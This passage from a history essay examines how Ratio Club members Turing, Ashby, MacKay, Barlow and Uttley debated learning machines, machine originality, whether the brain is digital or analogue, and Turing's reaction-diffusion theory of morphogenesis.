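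Greif finds a clearer division in their biology. Ashby, like Darwin, explained adaptation by random variation followed by selection. In his work on living forms, Turing drew on D'Arcy Thompson, a Scottish biologist who thought that physical and mathematical laws explained the shapes of organisms and doubted how much natural selection could explain. Greif says that Turing "at least implicitly" went along with this scepticism. That is doubtful as a general description of Turing, because when he wrote about learning he took natural selection as the pattern for improving his child machine.

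The Royal Signals Institution's *Turing, Cybernetics and the Forgotten Histories of AI* summarises a lecture in which Colin Williams described Turing and his British contemporaries as deeply engaged in the cybernetic tradition, and dated its split from symbolic AI to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College in the United States. Turing's membership of the Ratio Club and his interest in learning support Williams's view of him. But Turing can't have read Wiener before the spring of 1949, and the logical rules he considered building into the child machine would have suited symbolic AI. He died two years before the Dartmouth conference, so he never had to choose between the two approaches.

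### Can a machine outplay its designer?

Both men faced an old objection to their learning machines. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If this is true of all machines, a machine that learns is only carrying out its designer's orders indirectly.

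Turing gave several replies to Lovelace in the *Mind* paper. He agreed with Douglas Hartree that she had no evidence of machines that could think for themselves, but that this did not prove such machines impossible. He then argued from universality, as he had with Ashby. The Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so if any discrete-state machine could originate something, Babbage's could have done so too, given enough speed and storage. The argument is valid, but it does not show that any such machine exists.

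Another form of the objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work had not simply grown out of what his teachers had taught him. He answered the complaint that machines never surprise us by saying that they surprised him all the time, often because he had calculated carelessly. He expected critics to credit such surprises to his own mind rather than to the machine. His better reply was that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume, wrongly, that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. A machine that works out those consequences may therefore produce results its designer did not foresee.

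Ashby (1952), by contrast, used information theory in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* to argue that a machine's behaviour could go beyond what its designer had specified. Random processes, such as mutations in evolution, could supply information that the designer had not. *Chess*, an index to his journal on ashby.info, shows that he was already writing about both chess and evolution as "information amplifiers" in 1951. In another entry he worried that eliminating wrong moves at chess might eliminate too much.

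Hick objected that random processes could not be a source of information. The disagreement depends partly on what "information" means. Suppose one of 1,024 possible strategies would beat the designer. Picking it out takes ten yes-or-no answers, or ten bits. By the measure of Claude Shannon, the American founder of information theory, a device that chooses among the strategies at random also produces ten bits with each choice. But the machine can't learn from those bits which strategy wins. It has to play each one to find out, and a win or loss supplies at most one bit. Hick would then be right that randomness contains no knowledge of chess, but Ashby could still be right that the machine might outplay its designer, since it would get that knowledge from the results of its games.

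Husbands and Holland write that Ashby's paper caused debate within the club, and that this debate led Hick to reply in *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, which had published the paper. They cite no letter or notebook for the debate, and no meeting on their list has chess in its title. The debate may have taken place on 6 November 1952, when Hick spoke on the design of randomising devices and Walter spoke on Ashby's book *Design for a Brain*.

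An earlier discussion is better documented. Ashby recorded in his journal that at a club meeting in 1950 he talked with Gold and Pringle about how much information it takes to specify a machine, and therefore how much an animal's genes must contain. Gold refuted his argument by pointing out that once the machinery for producing something is in place, a single bit of information can make it produce the most complicated organisation. This is directly relevant to Ashby's later question because it means that a short specification can have a very complicated result even without any random process.

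J. B. S. Haldane, a geneticist who had helped work out the mathematics of natural selection, took part in the dispute in print. He had hosted Wiener in England in 1947 but did not belong to the club. His three-page contribution, "The Mechanical Chess-Player", appeared in the journal's next issue, as the contents list at the National Library of the Netherlands shows.

Turing's replies to Lovelace are also known only from print, and there is no sign that he joined the argument over Ashby's paper. He had the opportunity, since he, Ashby and Hick all appear in the photograph from the club's Cambridge meeting in May 1952, the month the paper came out. The envelope from Gandy contains five offprints, the latest of which is Ashby's paper.

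## MacKay's doubts that the brain is like a digital computer

Turing had advised Ashby to study the brain on a digital computer, but Donald MacKay (1922–1987), another member of the club, thought such computers were a poor guide to the brain. MacKay was a physicist who had worked for the Admiralty from 1943 on electronic "sense organs" for automatic gun-directors. When the club began, he was writing a doctoral thesis on analogue computing at King's College London. In lectures of 1986, which Husbands and Holland quote, he recalled that "as an analogue computer man" he had felt strongly convinced that the brain was not a digital computer. He did not think it was an analogue computer in the conventional sense either, and wondering what else it could be led him into brain research.

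MacKay was recalling opinions he had held almost forty years earlier, but his writing from the time agrees with them. In 1949 he circulated a report on how to combine digital and analogue computers. *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2023) describes the report in detail. The precision of a digital computer depends on how many digits it can store. An analogue computer is usually accurate to only a few decimal places, but in MacKay's day it could do some calculations, such as integration, faster and more cheaply. MacKay gave the report to Warren McCulloch at the club's first meeting, and McCulloch circulated it in the United States.

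In June 1950 MacKay explained his doubts in two talks on BBC radio. Drawing on the scripts, Jones (2016) reports in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* that MacKay started with a digital computer's elementary operations, such as storing numbers in binary form. MacKay said engineers could make a computer appear to think, but "its opinions are not its own", it had no imagination, and its reasoning was entirely black and white. Jones finds this unconvincing, because nobody knew what the brain's elementary operations were, and they might have looked equally banal. J. Z. Young, the anatomist who attended several club meetings as a guest, took a different approach in his own BBC lectures that autumn. He thought the basic unit of biology was organisation, and he found that calculating machines gave useful hints about how an octopus decides to approach a crab and avoid a shark.

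### An artefact with its own opinions

MacKay left open the possibility that machines could behave like minds. On 13 November 1950, three and a half weeks before Turing's talk on educating a digital computer, he read a paper to a group of philosophers of science. The published abstract, *Mind-like Behaviour in Artefacts*, proposed a mechanism that might "in principle parallel all describable forms of human behaviour". MacKay said the paper was not about analogies between contemporary computing machines and brains.

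A full article with almost the same title followed in *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1951. In it, MacKay wrote that comparing existing calculating machines with brains had "done much to befog the real issue", which he took to be how far an artefact could in principle behave in ways that we normally regard as characteristic of a human mind. These included showing originality, independent opinions, preferences and prejudices. He preferred "artefact" to "machine" because many people assumed that a machine was servile by definition.

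According to Mendon-Plasek, MacKay's complaint was about the information that calculating machines used. The machines drew certain conclusions from exact data, which somebody had broken down into yes-or-no statements. People in conversation have data that are only moderately certain, and often the best they can do is estimate which of several conclusions is most probable.

MacKay therefore wanted to build probability into the mechanism. In his second radio talk he described an electronic gate that opens only when a signal exceeds a threshold that fluctuates at random. Suppose the threshold varies evenly between 40 and 60 units. A signal of 30 never opens the gate, a signal of 50 opens it half the time, and a signal of 55 opens it three times out of four. Raising the range makes the gate less likely to open and lowering it makes it more likely to open, but neither has to make the outcome certain.

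MacKay had already speculated in the 1949 report about the effects of such randomness. An artefact with too little would be predictable and unimaginative, while one with too much would suffer "distorted and hallucinatory impressions". The best arrangement was a strong signal with occasional extra noise, which would give the artefact bright ideas to follow up logically. He called these comparisons with people purely metaphorical.

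The artefact would also form its own concepts. A machine can recognise a triangle by comparing each shape with a stored template, but the template may fail on cases its designer did not expect. MacKay suggested thinking of a blindfolded person who runs a finger round the outline. For this person, a triangle is the sequence of movements needed to trace it. An artefact that worked this way could combine familiar movements into new sequences and so form concepts that nobody had given it. Its responses at one level could then become the material for the next, as when a reader goes from identifying letters to parsing a sentence. Two artefacts with different histories might describe the same thing differently, and MacKay thought their originality and prejudice would come from this.

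MacKay proposed the artefact more as an argument about what is possible than as a design. He did not offer it as a detailed model of the brain, and he thought building an artificial man was doubtless impracticable.

### Are nerve impulses digital?

Other members asked similar questions. Ashby's May 1950 list of topics included the question of which brain processes were recognisably "analogical" and which were digital. Barlow told Husbands and Holland that the members discussed this a great deal.

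The best reason for calling the brain digital was that a nerve fibre either fires or does not. In his interview with Husbands, Barlow recalled general agreement that nerves use impulses because impulses resist errors. If a varying voltage represents a quantity, any disturbance alters the message, and the receiver can't tell the disturbance from the signal. With an impulse, the receiver only has to detect whether it has arrived.

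But Barlow also recalled a consensus that if the brain was digital, "it wasn't digital in the way that computers are". Engineers usually treat 1 and 0 symmetrically, and when the two are equally common, each carries one bit of information. In a nerve, an impulse and its absence carry very different amounts. If a nerve cell fires in only one out of every hundred short intervals, an impulse carries about 6.6 bits by Shannon's measure, while a silent interval carries less than 0.02.

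Barlow was speaking in 2006, after a career studying how the brain represents information with few active cells. He may have remembered best the part of the discussion closest to his later work. But he mentioned that Rushton wrote a paper on some of these issues around the time of the club, so the subject itself was probably not a later addition.

Albert Uttley approached learning through probability, and the choice between digital and analogue hardware was not central to his work. His machines estimated conditional probabilities, or how likely one event is given that another has happened. If a bell has rung ten times and food has followed eight times, such a machine can estimate the probability of food after a bell as 0.8. Once the estimate is high enough, the machine can respond to the bell alone, as Pavlov's dogs did. When the club visited Malvern in May 1955, Uttley's group showed electronic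 and hydraulic systems that made inferences this way. Husbands and Holland say that Jack Good's talks on probability may have influenced him. Barlow thought that some of Uttley's ideas were very good but that he explained them badly, and that the club's more precise members could be curt with him.

### Turing's reply to the continuity objection

Turing accepted that the brain is not literally a digital computer. He wrote in *Mind* that the nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine, because a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a nerve cell may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. The physiologists in the club might have objected that impulses are all-or-nothing, but the timing of impulses can vary smoothly, so Turing's general point still holds.

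He also attached little importance to the fact that brains and modern computers both use electricity. Babbage's mechanical engine was universal too, so electricity could not be essential. He advised anyone seeking similarities to look for "mathematical analogies of function".

His answer to the objection was that the questioner in the imitation game could not take advantage of the difference between a continuous machine and a digital one. He illustrated this with a differential analyser, an analogue machine for solving equations, which belongs to the same general class as the machines in MacKay's thesis. Some of these machines typed their answers, so they could play the game. If a questioner asks one for the value of π, which is about 3.1416, its answer will contain a small error. A digital computer cannot predict exactly what the error will be, but it can choose an answer at random with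 suitable probabilities:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3.12 | 0.05 |
| 3.13 | 0.15 |
| 3.14 | 0.55 |
| 3.15 | 0.19 |
| 3.16 | 0.06 |

To do this, the computer could draw a whole number from 1 to 100 and answer 3.12 for 1 to 5, 3.13 for 6 to 20, 3.14 for 21 to 75, and so on. Turing thought the questioner would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

The example shows that an imitation can succeed without reproducing each answer of the original. But someone must know roughly how often the analyser makes each error. An engineer could measure this, whereas in 1950 nobody knew the corresponding probabilities for a brain. The argument therefore answers the objection from continuity in principle, but nearly all the work of programming a computer to imitate a brain would remain.

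Turing returned to the question in "Can Digital Computers Think?", the third of five BBC talks by British computing pioneers, broadcast on 15 May 1951. No recordings survive, but *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) summarises the transcripts. In the first talk, Hartree had assured listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly and without thinking". Turing argued that if real brains are a sort of machine, then a digital computer, "suitably programmed, will behave like a brain".

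Turing set several conditions for a computer to imitate a brain. The brain's behaviour must be predictable in principle by calculation, and the computer must have enough storage, enough speed and the right program. He thought that existing computers might already be fast enough, but that the task would probably take one at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester machine.

The condition about prediction is the hardest to check, and Turing admitted that people could reasonably challenge it. He mentioned the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who had argued that quantum mechanics makes such predictions impossible even in theory. Drawing on Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, Jones's 2016 article raises the further possibility that a brain might obey physical laws and still do something that no step-by-step calculation could reproduce. The method in the π example would help with quantum randomness,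 because the computer would need only the probabilities of different outcomes, but not if those probabilities were impossible to calculate.

### Where Turing and MacKay disagreed

MacKay was probably in America when Turing gave this talk, since he spent 1951 visiting laboratories there and working with McCulloch. No record describes an argument between the two men at the club. The clearest evidence of how MacKay saw their difference is *From Mechanism to Mind* (MacKay, 1953), a paper he read in November 1952 to the Victoria Institute, a society concerned with science and religion. He cited the *Mind* paper as one source of ways to add limited indeterminacy to a deterministic machine. He then described "an opposite approach", which was to start with a machine that behaves more or less at random and gradually give it order and purpose.

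MacKay's example was a typewriter with 5,000 keys, each of which prints a whole English word. At first a mechanism strikes keys at random and prints nonsense. MacKay proposed weighting each word's chances according to the words before it, so that after "eaten my" the machine would favour words for food. He admitted that supplying all these weights by hand would take an enormous amount of work. Even if the choice depended on only the previous two words, the machine would need 5,000 × 5,000 × 5,000 weights, or 125 billion. He therefore wanted the machine to acquire them itself. A person could sit beside it, as one would with a child, and signal whether its output made sense, and successful sequences would become more frequent.

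This is similar to the education of Turing's child machine. The two approaches were less opposed than MacKay thought, since Turing's unorganised machines of 1948 also began without a plan. MacKay probably did not know about that work, which was unpublished.

A digital computer with a random element could also imitate MacKay's gate. It would draw a number between 40 and 60, compare it with the signal, and open the gate if the signal was larger. Anthony Oettinger, a young American visiting Cambridge, ran a similar program on the university's EDSAC computer. His supervisor had given him Turing's *Mind* paper in October 1951, and he found it "funny as hell in parts". Oettinger's program took in a number, replied with another, and adjusted its replies when a person approved or disapproved. Its replies depended on thresholds and random fluctuations, so it could make mistakes and learn something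 new from them.

Mendon-Plasek thinks the resemblance to MacKay's ideas is no coincidence. Oettinger attended the club in February 1952 and visited MacKay at King's College shortly afterwards, while revising his paper. But he had been working on the program since the previous autumn, so those conversations can hardly have been its origin. He may have read MacKay's article earlier.

MacKay and Turing disagreed more definitely over randomness. MacKay's test for a deterministic artefact was to give two identical copies the same information and see whether they always behaved identically. Turing thought that the digits of π would normally pass for random choices. Both could be right, because two copies that started from the same digit of π would make the same choices and so be shown to be deterministic, but the questioner in the imitation game has only one machine to examine.

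MacKay and Turing agreed about behaviour more than MacKay's remarks about calculating machines suggest. In *From Mechanism to Mind*, MacKay concluded that an artefact could in principle meet any test for mental attributes that people could specify. He referred readers to his contribution to "Mentality in Machines", a 1952 symposium of the Aristotelian Society, for the argument that designers could remedy any deficiency once it was specified. The limit was our knowledge of psychology. He said it was "not proven" whether an artificial personality could ever be fully human, and he thought that Christians had no reason to rule it out.

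MacKay's denial that the brain was a digital computer was compatible with Turing's claim that a digital computer could imitate it, just as a computer can calculate the orbit of Mars without resembling Mars. Turing asked whether a program could produce the right behaviour, while MacKay asked what kind of system normally produces it. They did disagree about method, since Turing expected to learn about thinking by programming digital computers and MacKay thought that the computers of the day encouraged people to ask the wrong questions. On 11 December 1952 MacKay spoke to the Ratio Club on "Perils of Self-awareness in Machines", but only the title of the talk survives.

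### How chemicals can make a pattern

In his last known talk to the club, on 8 February 1952, Turing applied mathematics to a continuous process in living things. Oettinger wrote in a letter the day before that Turing would speak and that MacKay and Walter would host. Husbands and Holland describe the talk as an account of the theory Turing published later that year in "The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis". Barlow remembered Turing explaining to the club how reacting and diffusing chemicals could produce patterns.

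An early embryo can be nearly uniform, yet it develops distinct parts. Turing showed that diffusion, which normally evens things out, as when ink spreads through water, can create differences if two chemicals react with each other and spread at different rates. One of them, X, promotes the production of both chemicals. The other, Y, suppresses both and spreads faster. Where there happens to be slightly more X, the tissue makes more of both, but much of the extra Y spreads to the surroundings. X can then build up in that spot while Y suppresses it nearby.

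Turing's paper includes a simple case with two neighbouring cells. Each cell makes X at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1 and Y at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1, where a negative rate means that it destroys the chemical. If both cells contain one unit of each chemical, both rates are zero and nothing changes. Now suppose that by chance the first cell has 1.06 units of X and 1.02 of Y, and the second has 0.94 and 0.98. Y passes between the cells nine times as readily as X, which gives these rates for the first cell:

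| Chemical | Produced | Lost to the second cell | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.18 | 0.06 | +0.12 |
| Y | 0.22 | 0.18 | +0.04 |

The first cell's excess was 0.06 of X and 0.02 of Y, so each excess is growing at a rate of twice its size per unit of time. The second cell falls behind by the same amounts. Without diffusion between the cells, these differences would eventually die away. In a long row or sheet of cells, the same process can produce regularly spaced peaks, which might become stripes, spots or the beginnings of limbs. Chance starts the pattern, and the rates of reaction and diffusion determine its spacing. Turing suggested that genes might act by setting these rates.

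The theory also illustrates Gold's point to Ashby that a short specification can produce a complicated organisation. Turing used a digital computer to work on its equations for smoothly changing chemicals, which shows that the difference between continuous and digital processes worried him little in practice.

In his interview with Husbands, Barlow recalled a comparison that may show how Turing connected growth with the brain. At a meeting Barlow did not date, Turing was talking about pictures of groups of hundreds of nerve cells, which seemed to be arranged partly at random. He said he did not know how to put it, but "they are more like a tree than a horse". Horses all have four legs in the same places, but two oaks that grow in the same general way have different branches. If the brain grows like an oak, its genes need not specify every connection, and some of its organisation may have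 to come from experience. Barlow did not remember whether Turing drew that conclusion.
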